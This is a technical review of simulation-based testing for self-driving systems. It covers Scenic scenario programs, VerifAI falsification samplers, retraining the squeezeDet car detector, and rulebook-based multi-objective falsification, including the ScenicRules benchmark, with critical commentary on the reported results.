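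Semantic adversarial analysis moves the car, turns it or dims the light, rather than altering pixels, and looks for mistakes that make the whole system break its requirement. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an input as adversarial if it leads the system to violate its specification. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia don't dismiss pixel changes, which matter if somebody may be tampering with the input, but they argue for giving priority to changes that could arise naturally. That is surely right for a braking system whose main hazard is bad light.

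In the general scheme, one program analyses the system and another analyses the network. The first passes the region of uncertainty to the second, which looks for mistakes there, using evenly spread samples or an adapted pixel attack, and returns any it finds. If a mistake doesn't cause a violation, the first program updates the region and the search continues until it finds a violation, proves that there is none or runs out of time.

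The paper also describes an attempt to repair a network. Its example, which the journal version covers too, is a car in a driving simulator that brakes for cows. The team trained a small network on 800 of 1,000 road pictures, and it reached 95% accuracy on held-out pictures. They then varied the cow's position (by up to 4 m to either side), its orientation and the amount of red in the picture. This time they skipped the two imaginary networks and ran the simulator on misclassified pictures. In most of these runs, the car hit the cow, though the journal version gives no count.

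Adding misclassified pictures to the training set didn't solve the problem. The retrained networks scored about 92% on validation pictures, but the car still hit obstacles placed in the troublesome positions. It hit them at lower speed, apparently because the network detected them earlier. The requirement forbids any collision, however light, so the car still failed it.

In a second attempt, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia changed the training penalty so that it applied only when the network was clearly more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one. With a tolerance of 0.1, accuracy on the counterexamples reached 89%, but accuracy on the original test pictures was 50%. I doubt this was an improvement. A network that gives "cow" and "not cow" equal confidence for every picture incurs no penalty under this rule. Its log-loss, a standard measure of how far its confidence is from the truth,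 would be 0.69. The reported values were 0.70 and 0.68, so the network had probably learned very little. The researchers called the result very preliminary.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ranks perception errors by how hard a car would have to brake or steer as a result. In one recorded scene, a detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Braking to avoid that vehicle would have required a deceleration of at least 10 m/s², the highest value on the scale, but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. The car in the 2017 study could only brake, so its region of uncertainty might be smaller if it could also steer. The ranking also covers false alarms, which the 2017 study left out, since there was always a vehicle ahead and the requirement did not penalise unnecessary braking.

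## Scenic programs for testing and retraining a car detector

The pasted cars in the braking study had three settings: position across the road, distance and brightness. A scene of a busy street has far more, and they can't vary independently. As Fremont and colleagues point out, a program that places 12 cars at random will turn some of them sideways and put others on top of each other. With Scenic, a tester specifies which arrangements make sense, and the other details are chosen at random within those limits. The 2019 paper on the language introduces it with the example of a badly parked car, then uses it to test and retrain a neural network that finds cars in pictures.

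### Ten lines of Scenic

This program extends the badly parked car. It uses the syntax of Scenic 3, in which the word `new` creates an object.

```
 1  model scenic.simulators.gta.model
 2  param weather = Uniform('CLEAR', 'RAIN')
 3  param time = Range(8, 20) * 60
 4  ego = new Car
 5  spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
 6  skew = Uniform(1, -1) * Range(10, 20) deg
 7  parked = new Car left of spot by Range(0.4, 1),
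 8               facing skew relative to roadDirection
 9  require (distance to parked) < 25
10  require[0.5] (distance to parked) < 10
```

Line 1 loads a library for the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), which will draw the pictures. The library defines cars, roads and kerbs, and the direction of traffic at each point on a road. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so with a different library it can describe a Mars rover among rocks.

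Lines 2 and 3 set values that Scenic simply passes to the game. The weather is clear or rainy with equal probability, and the time, given in minutes after midnight, is anywhere between 8 am and 8 pm.

Line 4 creates the car that carries the camera. Every program must name this car `ego`. `Car` is a class, a template with default values. Since the line specifies nothing else, the defaults place the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.

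Line 5 picks a random point on the part of the kerb that the ego car can see. An `OrientedPoint` has a direction as well as a position, and here it takes the direction of the road. Line 6 picks an angle between 10 and 20 degrees to either side. The variable `skew` keeps that value, so two cars that both used it would be crooked by the same amount.

Lines 7 and 8 create the parked car with two specifiers, phrases that each set some of an object's properties. The first puts the car's right side 0.4 to 1 m from the kerb, and the second turns the car relative to the direction of traffic. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north.

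The position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the model of car Scenic has picked. Scenic works out the order in which to compute these properties, so the specifiers can be written in any order. It reports an error if the properties depend on each other in a circle. For example, Scenic needs a car's heading to place it to the left of a bare point, but `facing roadDirection` needs the car's position to compute that heading.

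Line 9 is a hard constraint, which every scene must meet. Line 10 is a soft constraint, intended to hold in at least half of the scenes. By default, Scenic also requires that objects lie inside the workspace (in this library, the road), do not overlap, and are visible to the ego car.

### Drawing a scene

To produce a scene, Scenic draws a value for each random quantity and then checks the constraints. If any constraint fails, it discards all the values and draws again. This method, called rejection sampling, preserves the relative probabilities that the program gives to the acceptable scenes.

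The finished scenes can still differ from what the writer intended. A car 4.6 m long and 1.8 m wide, at 10° to a straight kerb, fits on the road if the gap in line 7 is at least 0.39 m, which it always is. At 20°, one corner crosses the kerb unless the gap is at least 0.73 m, so Scenic rejects more than half of those attempts. Cars at 20° therefore appear in the finished scenes less than half as often as cars at 10°, although line 6 makes both angles equally likely.

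Fremont and colleagues define a soft constraint as a hard constraint that Scenic enforces with the stated probability and otherwise ignores, and they say the condition then holds at least that often. Suppose only 10% of otherwise acceptable scenes have the parked car within 10 m. If Scenic decides once for each finished scene whether to enforce line 10, half of the scenes must meet the condition and a tenth of the others meet it by chance, for a total of 55%.

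However, under the paper's formal definition, the sampler discards a failed attempt together with its decision about whether to enforce the constraint. Attempts that ignore line 10 succeed ten times as often as attempts that enforce it, so only 18% of the finished scenes meet it. The promised minimum holds only if the sampler keeps its decision after a rejection, so anyone using a soft constraint to balance a training set should count how many scenes meet it.

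Rejection becomes slow when acceptable scenes are rare. Ten independent constraints that each hold half the time need about 1,000 attempts per scene on average, and a program with contradictory constraints runs forever. The wording of a program also affects its speed. A car placed anywhere on 50 km of road will rarely be in the 50 m that the ego car can see, so Scenic rejects most attempts. Scenic already requires the car to be visible, so writing `new Car visible` adds no constraint, but it makes Scenic choose only from visible positions.

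Scenic also prunes the map before it starts, removing positions that could never lead to an acceptable scene. The first three methods below date from 2019, and Fremont and colleagues added the fourth in the extended version in the 2023 volume of the journal Machine Learning.

| What the program implies | What Scenic can remove |
|---|---|
| A car 1.8 m wide must fit on the road | Centre positions within 0.9 m of the road's edge |
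| An oncoming car must be within 40 m | Stretches of road with no opposing traffic within 40 m |
| Cars stand side by side across three lanes | Streets too narrow for them, unless another road is close enough to hold some of the cars |
| A car with a top speed of 15 m/s must reach a junction within 10 s | Starting points more than 150 m from the junction |

Pruning doesn't change the distribution, because every scene it rules out would have failed anyway. In the 2019 experiments, it could reduce the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. All the reasonable scenarios the team tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

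Scenic can find these patterns before it draws any values only if the program's structure is fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't allow an `if` statement that sets up a scene to depend on anything random. For example, a writer can't use an `if` statement to add the rule "if it is raining, park further from the kerb" to the program above.

### SqueezeDet in Grand Theft Auto V

The team used these programs to test squeezeDet, the driving detector in which the group had earlier found blind spots. The detector draws a box around each car it finds in a picture. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cars it finds. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the area the two boxes cover together.

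GTA V has no public format for describing scenes, so the team wrote a plugin that places cars by calling the game's internal functions. To map the roads, they converted a bird's-eye image of the game world to black and white and detected the kerbs. The map had errors, so they removed pictures of cars on pavements and central reservations by hand.

For the first experiment they wrote four general scenarios, with one, two, three and four cars, each facing within 10° of the direction of traffic. They generated 1,000 images from each scenario for a training set of 4,000, and another 50 from each for a test set of 200. They then fixed the time and weather to make two specialised test sets.

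| Test pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the detector found nearly as many of the cars, but more than a quarter of its boxes were wrong. A single score for the general set would have hidden this. Fremont and colleagues plausibly suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights, but the experiment changed the weather and the light together, so it can't separate their effects.

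The second experiment dealt with cars that partly hide other cars. It started from Driving in the Matrix, a set of GTA V screenshots that another research group collected automatically while the game's own AI drove around at random. Detectors trained on these pictures worked well on real photographs. The Scenic team trained squeezeDet on 5,000 of the screenshots, then replaced 250 (5%) with pictures from a short Scenic program that puts one car partly behind another, and trained it again. The test sets had 200 pictures each, and the figures are averages over eight training runs.

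| Test pictures and measure | Trained on Matrix only | Trained with 5% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix pictures, precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Matrix pictures, recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Overlapping cars, precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlapping cars, recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by six points, with no loss on the original kind of picture. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the eight runs, the precision gain is unlikely to be luck, but the small gain in recall could be. Average precision, which combines precision and recall into one score, rose from 61.7 to 65.8 on the overlapping cars with much less variation between runs, so the improvement looks real.

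A cleaner version of the experiment used Scenic to generate both the ordinary and the overlapping pictures. The team started with 1,000 pictures of two cars in any arrangement and replaced 10%, 20% and then 30% of them with pictures of overlapping cars. Recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, 89.7% and 90.1%, with most of the gain coming from the first 20%. Results on ordinary two-car pictures hardly changed. Fremont and colleagues say that this repeats the earlier result, but here recall improved a lot and precision only slightly, the reverse of what happened with the Matrix pictures.

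In both versions, the extra training pictures and the overlapping test pictures came from the same Scenic program. The detector got better at detecting overlapping cars in pictures generated by that program. The experiments included no photographs of real overlapping cars, so they don't measure how much of the gain would carry over to real roads.

### From one bad picture to a better training set

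The third experiment began with one picture of a car seen from behind at a slight angle. The detector drew three boxes instead of one, for a precision of 33.3%. To find out why, the team wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 pictures from each. If precision rises when a feature varies, that feature probably contributed to the mistake.

| What varied | Precision |
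|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position and direction, slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, but still close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, still close, with the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
| Position, still close, and model | 58.6% |

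Recall was at least 98.6% throughout, so the problem was extra boxes. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the background mattered least.

The evidence for this is uneven. The case for closeness depends on the difference between 58.9% and 52.4% precision, which could easily be chance with about 150 cars in each set. The background also seems to matter more than the paper suggests. Precision was 80.3% when only the model and colour changed, but 61.3% when the background changed too.

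Retraining was a better test of the diagnosis. The training set had 4,000 pictures, each showing one car. The team replaced 400 of them with new ones, retrained the detector and tested it on 400 general pictures. For comparison, they tried classical augmentation, which here meant cropping, flipping and blurring the original bad picture.

| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
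| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The broader program worked best, and the altered copies made the detector worse. Fremont and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning the network learned the peculiarities of one picture instead of something general about close cars. The altered copies were a weak baseline, since 400 versions of one picture contain very little new information.

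In a test set with 1,000 cars, these percentages would mean that false boxes fell from about 190 to about 130, but the detector missed about 11 more cars. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the car uses the boxes, since a false box may cause needless braking and a missed car may cause a crash. Precision and recall don't measure these effects.

### Adding counterexamples automatically

In the third experiment, people had to look at the results and write each new program. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues had tried a more automatic method in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). They also used squeezeDet, but drew the road pictures with their own program. Their method searches for pictures that the network gets wrong and adds them to the training set. VerifAI later included the same method.

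VerifAI records the failures in an error table, which has a column for each semantic feature, such as a car's position or the brightness. According to Dreossi and colleagues, the study compared three ways of using such a table to choose the extra pictures:

- pick failures from the table at random
- pick the failures that are most alike
- find the combinations of features that vary most among the failures, using principal component analysis, and generate new pictures from them.

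Passive samplers fill the table with varied failures, while active samplers quickly find many similar ones. Similar failures help diagnose a single weakness, but training on them brings back the risk of overfitting seen with the altered copies.

Dreossi and colleagues describe training on counterexamples as an effective way to improve a model, but this claim is about the network, not the car's behavior. In the group's experiment with cows in the road, adding counterexamples to the training data only reduced the speed at which the car hit the obstacle, so a retrained detector still needs testing in the closed loop.

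### Cars that move

The first version of Scenic described a single moment. It could place a badly parked car but couldn't make it pull out as the ego car approached. The 2023 journal version covers behaviours, which are functions that choose an object's actions at each step of a simulation. This one would do for the parked car:

```
behavior PullOut():
    trigger = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
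        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The car waits until the ego car is within a randomly chosen distance, then drives off along its lane. At each step, Scenic sends the chosen actions to the simulator, which computes the physics and returns each object's new position. Inside a behaviour, an `if` or `while` may depend on random values.

A behaviour can also interrupt another. In an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a parked car pulls into the ego car's lane. The ego car follows the lane until something comes within a safety distance, then switches to a collision-avoidance behaviour. Once that finishes, the car goes back to following the lane. With interrupts, the program's writer doesn't have to put collision avoidance into every other behaviour.

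A Scenic program can also combine whole scenarios, either one after another or at the same time. It might choose at random between a jaywalker and a driver who runs a red light. Scenic considers only the scenarios that are possible at that place, so it won't choose the red-light scenario where there is no junction.

Constraints can now cover a whole run, for example by requiring the ego car to enter a junction at some point. Rejecting a run then wastes much more computing time, because Scenic may have to simulate it to the end before discarding it. The fourth kind of pruning reduces this waste by removing starting points from which the car could never arrive in time.

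Fremont and colleagues tried the new features on a driving program supplied with the CARLA simulator. The program had a planner and a controller but no perception. In their scenario, the car it drives turns right on a green light while another car runs a red light. They varied the junction, the other car's speed (5 to 12 m/s) and how close the two cars were when the light changed (10 to 30 m), and required the cars to stay more than 5 m apart.

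The program broke that rule in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% of 2,000 on another. Most failures happened when the cars were 15 to 25 m apart as the light changed. Junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m were the worst, because both cars often merged into the same lane at once. The team found this pattern because the same Scenic code ran at every four-way junction on both maps.

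### Three dimensions

Early Scenic also treated the world as flat and every object as a box. *GzScenic* (2021), which links Scenic to the robot simulator Gazebo, notes that Scenic could not yet arrange objects in three dimensions. A flat world is usually good enough for cars on a road, but Scenic could not place a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because the two boxes overlapped when seen from above and Scenic reported a collision.

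*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the boxes with exact shapes. Objects can now tilt and roll, and a program can place a chair on a floor or a submarine in a volume of water. Checking exact shapes for collisions takes longer, so Scenic first tries quick tests for the simple cases. These tests can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

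One test simulated the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum cleaner that had to clean a third of a furnished room within five minutes. The test included 25 simulations for each number of toys scattered on the floor, from 0 to 16. The average satisfaction value for this task fell as the number of toys increased. With 16 toys, the robot failed in 11 of 25 runs (44%), so the true failure rate for this scenario could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

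Scenic 3 also traces rays to determine what is visible to a camera. Earlier versions ignored obstacles and could label a car as visible when a building hid it. Training on such labels teaches a detector to report cars that aren't in the picture, so users had to remove the bad pictures by hand.

The new version accepts any requirement in linear temporal logic, a form of temporal logic without explicit time limits. Vin and colleagues used such a requirement to generate the hardest cases for a car at a junction, in which a crossing car stays hidden until it is less than 75 m away. They wrote that constraint in one line, while a comparable rule about the order in which three cars enter a junction took eight lines in the previous version.

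Scenic's documentation covers version 3 and warns that older programs may need small changes. The group's papers use Scenic with GTA V, CARLA, the LGSVL driving simulator, the X-Plane flight simulator and the Webots robot simulator. Adding another simulator requires writing a library of object types and an interface that translates scenes into the simulator's format. Users no longer have to write programs by hand. *ScenicRules* (2026) generates them from a list of manoeuvres and positions, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models write them.

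### Where the probabilities come from

Every Scenic program assigns probabilities, but Scenic does not check them against real traffic. In the squeezeDet experiments, the default car colours followed real-world statistics, but the cars' positions were uniform over the road and the 13 car models were equally likely. Every time of day was also equally likely, although a real street has far more cars at five in the afternoon than at three in the morning.

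This hardly matters when the aim is to find failures, and it can even help in training. The overlapping cars helped because the team deliberately included more of them than a random drive would have produced.

The distribution of scenes matters when the aim is to estimate a failure rate. The 21% failure rate in CARLA, for example, applies to scenarios in which the other driver always runs the red light. Similarly, squeezeDet would have an average precision of about 79% on a test set split equally between sunny noons and rainy midnights, but about 85% if only 5% of the set were rainy midnights.

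Fremont and colleagues note that a program can use probabilities learned from data, such as those for the distance between two cars. Someone still has to collect that data and check the fitted program against recordings not used in the fitting. Links between conditions also have to be learned from data and checked. Drivers may leave longer gaps in the rain, but a program that draws the weather and the gaps separately will produce the same distribution of gaps in rain as in sunshine.

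## VerifAI on traffic cones and a reconstructed crash

A Scenic program samples each scene without using the results of earlier simulations. VerifAI adds a search in which the result of one simulation can influence the choice of the next. Dreossi and colleagues introduced the toolkit in 2019 with a few small case studies, including one about a car that has to get past a broken-down vehicle.

### One test from start to finish

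In this simulation, a disabled car and some traffic cones block the road. The approaching car follows its lane with ordinary line-detection software, while a neural network based on squeezeDet estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 m, the car changes lane, then goes back to following the lines. It must keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot during the lane change.

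VerifAI has four modules: a feature space, a search, a monitor and an error table. The feature space lists everything that may vary. A user can write it as a Scenic program or build it from ranges and lists of options. The documentation page *Basic Usage* builds a feature space for the cone scenario from 13 values. They set the car's starting position, cruising speed and reaction time, the disabled car's angle and colour, small shifts in the cones' positions, and one of five states for each of three cones.

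A sampler in the search module picks the 13 values, and VerifAI sends them over a network connection to the simulator, here Webots. Webots runs the drive and returns the trajectory. The monitor then computes the satisfaction value ρ, or another score that the user wrote as a Python function. If the score is below a threshold, VerifAI adds the 13 values to the error table as a row.

The threshold is easy to get wrong. The documentation's example sets it at 0.5, which works for a monitor that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the monitor returns ρ in metres, a threshold of 0.5 also puts runs that met the requirement by up to half a metre in the error table.

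Dreossi and colleagues report that active samplers guided by ρ found failures efficiently, though they give no counts. In the failure they describe, the disabled car behind the cones was orange, the network detected it instead of the cones, and the approaching car crashed. In the February 2019 preprint, they wrote that the approaching car began its lane change too late, but in the published paper, they wrote that it began too early and never finished. The difference matters to an engineer because a late start suggests that the network overlooked the cones, while an early one suggests that it mistook the disabled car for a cone and judged it to be close because it looked large.

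In the documentation's version, the red component of the colour varies from 0.5 to 1, green from 0.25 to 0.75 and blue from 0 to 0.5. The middle of that range is a brownish orange, and the range excludes white, black and bright blue. If the 2019 experiment used the same limits, they had already steered the search towards orange, and the sampler had much less to discover than the result suggests.

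### Choosing the next test

Uniform random sampling picks each test independently of the others. It is slow to find rare failures, but it is the right choice for estimating how often a system fails.

A Halton sequence spreads the tests evenly. It repeatedly halves the range of one feature, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, and divides the range of another by three, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on. This suits a first look at a system, or collecting varied failures for retraining. It works less well with many features, because each one needs its own prime number. The ninth and tenth primes are 23 and 29, so over the first 22 tests the ninth and tenth features both increase steadily, and no test combines a low value of one with a high value of the other.

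Simulated annealing makes a small change to the current test and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the "temperature", falls as the search goes on. A rise of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 1 and less than a 1% chance when T is 0.1. The search can therefore climb out of a local minimum early on and settle later. It works best if similar scenes have similar scores. Dreossi and colleagues class it as a passive sampler, but VerifAI's *Search Techniques*, another page of the documentation, lists it as active, which is correct for the standard algorithm, since it can't run without scores.

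Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untested scene and how uncertain that prediction is, and the sampler picks a scene with either a bad predicted score or high uncertainty. The extra calculation is worthwhile if each simulation takes minutes. The method becomes slow after thousands of tests, and its predictions are usually poor if there are many features.

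Cross-entropy sampling shifts its tests towards values that have produced low scores. VerifAI's version splits the range of each feature into equal buckets (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*). The following example shows one update in the method's textbook form, with invented numbers. The feature is a cruising speed between 10 and 20 m/s, and all five buckets start out equally likely. After ten tests, the sampler selects the four with the lowest scores, one from the middle bucket and three from the fastest. Each bucket's new probability is half its old one plus half its share of those four tests.

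| Speed (m/s) | 10–12 | 12–14 | 14–16 | 16–18 | 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the four lowest scores | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| New probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

The method is named after the cross-entropy between the shares q and the probabilities p, −Σ q log p, which is smallest when p equals q. Each update keeps half of the old probability so that one unlucky batch doesn't rule out a bucket. Even so, if the next four lowest scores all come from the fastest bucket, its probability rises to 74%.

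This is a quick way to collect many examples of one failure. But the sampler adjusts each feature separately, so it can't learn which combinations of values cause failures. Suppose the car fails when it is fast and the obstacle is orange, and also when it is slow and the obstacle is grey. The sampler will favour all four values, and about half of its tests will pair fast with grey or slow with orange, which don't cause the failure.

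No search method is best for every system. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on systems with AI controllers. Each algorithm failed to break at least one system that another algorithm broke.

### Reading the error table

VerifAI applies principal component analysis to ordered features (such as speed) in the error table, as in the squeezeDet retraining study. For unordered features, such as the state of a cone, it lists the most common values.

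A value that is common among the failures isn't necessarily their cause. If 90 of 100 failures involve an orange car, that is informative only if orange cars appeared in well under 90% of the tests. An active sampler makes this harder to judge, because once it has found a failure with an orange car, it tests more orange cars. The documentation's example records only the failures, so nobody could check afterwards how common a value was across all the tests. Anyone using the table for diagnosis will need the option that saves the passing runs as well.

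### A crash in Tempe and a balancing pole

In March 2017, one of Uber's self-driving cars was going straight through a junction in Tempe, Arizona, when a human driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a short Scenic program that puts both cars at random points on their lanes and places stopped cars between them, one of them 5 to 8 m behind another. The turning car follows an ideal path that the team calculated from map data. The other car either keeps a constant speed or brakes hard when a simulated "smart intersection" warns it.

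The team ran simulations from random starting positions, without a guided search. By varying the start, they could find how much warning the car needs to avoid a collision reliably, but the paper doesn't give the figure. As a rough estimate, a car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a can stop before the crossing point if the warning comes at least v/(2a) seconds before it would have reached that point. At 15 m/s and 7.5 m/s², this is one second, plus any delay in the message or the brakes. A shorter warning may be enough if slowing down gives the other car time to clear the junction, which simulation can account for.

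Confidence that a warning time found this way is safe depends on the number of runs. If 100 random runs with a given warning produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be about 3%. The simulated cars also had no perception and didn't run Uber's software, so the experiment is about the warning system, not the car that crashed.

The team also tried VerifAI on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They trained a neural network to do this over 100,000 episodes, then used VerifAI to vary the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. During training, the network lost reward if the cart moved more than 2.4 m or the pole leaned more than 12°. The tests used slightly different limits, and the network failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations.

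It isn't clear what that number means. The paper's text says the training reward guided the sampling, but the figure's caption says the configurations were random. If they were random, the failure rate over the chosen ranges is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. If the reward guided the search, 38 is just the number of failures it found.

The team also used VerifAI to search for successes instead of failures. A second network had to learn to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill, and VerifAI varied the training algorithm and the amount of training data to find settings that worked. Principal component analysis of the successes then showed which settings mattered most.

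### Several requirements at once

A real car must meet many requirements, some more important than others. Viswanadha and colleagues extended VerifAI to search for runs that break several of them at once. They also had it run five simulations in parallel. In 30 minutes on each of seven driving scenarios, the parallel version completed 2.7 to 5 times as many tests as the serial one.

Viswanadha and colleagues kept a separate score for each requirement. This avoids merging the requirements into one formula, which would combine margins in different units into a single score, a problem that Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe as widely recognised. They ranked the requirements in a rulebook, a structure that Andrea Censi and colleagues published in 2019. A rulebook is a diagram with arrows from more important rules to less important ones, and it can leave some pairs unranked. One run counts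 as a worse failure than another if, for every rule on which it does better, there is a more important rule on which it does worse. For example, if avoiding pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, a run in which the car hits a pedestrian but stays in its lane is worse than one in which it crosses the line and hits nobody.

To search with a rulebook, they turned the cross-entropy sampler into a multi-armed bandit sampler. The name comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Each bucket is a machine, and the sampler picks the one with the highest value of

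Q = (share of visits that found a counterexample) + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of tests and n is the number in that bucket. The square root is a bonus for neglected buckets. Suppose there are two buckets after 100 tests. One has had 90 tests and 27 counterexamples, so its Q is 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62. The other has had 10 tests and no counterexamples, so its Q is 0 + 0.96. The sampler tries the neglected bucket, and if it keeps finding nothing there, it goes back to the productive one after about 15 more tests.

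VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification*, the documentation for this extension, says that the bandit sampler makes the search less sensitive to the results of the first few tests. In the driving scenarios, it found slightly fewer counterexamples than the cross-entropy sampler, but they were more varied. With a rulebook, it keeps a list of the worst combinations of broken rules found so far and rewards the buckets that produced them. When it finds a worse combination, it removes from the list any that the new one outranks.

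The main test had a car approaching a junction together with five others, with a separate rule to keep 5 m away from each.

| Search | Most rules broken, one simulation at a time | Most rules broken, five in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, no priorities | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Bandit, either of two rulebooks | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-entropy, one combined score | none found | none found |

The combined score counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five rules, so it equalled the largest of the five margins. A run that came within 1 m of four cars but stayed 40 m from the fifth would score +35, and the four near misses would not influence the sampler. This scoring rule explains why cross-entropy failed, but it also makes the comparison less useful, because few testers would define failure that way.

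### Priorities that change during a run

Some rules matter only part of the time. *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an obstacle blocking a car's lane. Far from the obstacle, the most important rule is to stay on the correct side of the centreline. Close to it, avoiding the obstacle comes first, and once the car has passed, the avoidance rule no longer applies. The paper's dynamic rulebook is a sequence of ordinary rulebooks, with conditions for moving from one to the next. VerifAI cuts each run into the corresponding segments and scores each segment by its own rulebook. Each segment also has its own sampler, and the samplers take turns choosing tests.

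Chang and colleagues also changed the bandit sampler, which discarded its information about lesser failures whenever it found a worse one and could then get stuck. In their version, each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. With five rules in strict order, breaking only the top one scores 16, while breaking the other four scores 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. The sampler adds up these values for each bucket, so it can learn from both failures.

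They tested this on ten segments from three driving scenarios and one household robot scenario. The new sampler had a higher average error value than the bandit sampler in eight of the ten. In the obstacle example, 31.3% of the runs broke a rule before the car got close to the obstacle, compared with 5.7% under a single fixed rulebook. Some of that gain probably comes from giving the segment its own sampler. The robot scenario better supports changing priorities, because the robot must first keep away from a person and later bring that person a box, which no fixed rulebook could require.

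### A benchmark with 19 rules

*ScenicRules*, published in February 2026 by a team that includes Chang and Seshia, applies this approach to a larger set of requirements: 19 rules in seven groups. The groups are safety-critical, road compliance, safety-enhancing, precautionary, social interpretability (driving predictably), progress and comfort. Users rank the groups instead of the individual rules, so for an ambulance they can move progress above road compliance. The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, chosen to cover a wide range of manoeuvres, and 27 near-accidents from collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model wrote the near-accident programs, and people corrected them.

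The team checked the rules against a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic situations. The rulebook's ranking matched people's preferences in 80.9% of pairs. That is a good result, since an individual annotator typically agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time. Reordering the groups separately for each situation raised agreement to 86%. However, the team seems to have chosen the orders using the same answers it scored them on, so the increase doesn't show that the new orders would predict preferences in a new situation.

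They then tested two driving agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 30 runs of each scenario. One was a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other was a learned policy that comes with the simulator. Error values run from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

| Scenarios | Planner: runs breaking a rule | Planner: average error value | Learned policy: runs breaking a rule | Learned policy: average error value |
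|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The planner did better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents, perhaps because it sticks to its path. The percentages are not crash rates, because a run can count as a failure for leaving the middle of the lane or accelerating sharply, even if nobody was in danger.

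### Repeated failures and misleading scores

Papers on falsification often compare samplers by how many counterexamples they find, which favours samplers that find the same bug repeatedly, such as two hundred crashes into the same orange car. *ScenicRules* also counts the different combinations of rules broken, which is more informative. In common scenarios with a pedestrian, it found 291 combinations for the planner and 350 for the learned policy. This count still can't separate causes, because two unrelated faults may break the same rules. A more reliable approach is to fix the first bug, or exclude the conditions that trigger it, and search again.

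Viswanadha and colleagues require the centres of the cars to stay at least 5 m apart, and say that breaking this rule roughly corresponds to a collision or near-collision. But traffic lanes are often about 3.5 m wide, so two cars that pass safely in neighbouring lanes also break it. A sampler that uses this distance as its score and minimises it may find many cases of ordinary overtaking.

Error values don't measure how badly a run breaks a rule, so a scrape and a head-on crash count the same. In Chang and colleagues' lane-change scenario, the new sampler had higher error values than the bandit sampler, but the bandit's runs came closer on average to two of the three other vehicles. A run can also have a high error value without breaking most of the rules, because the weights double. With 19 rules in strict order, a run that broke only the top six would score 0.98. *ScenicRules* nevertheless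 takes its maximum values of up to 0.999 as evidence of runs that broke nearly all the rules.

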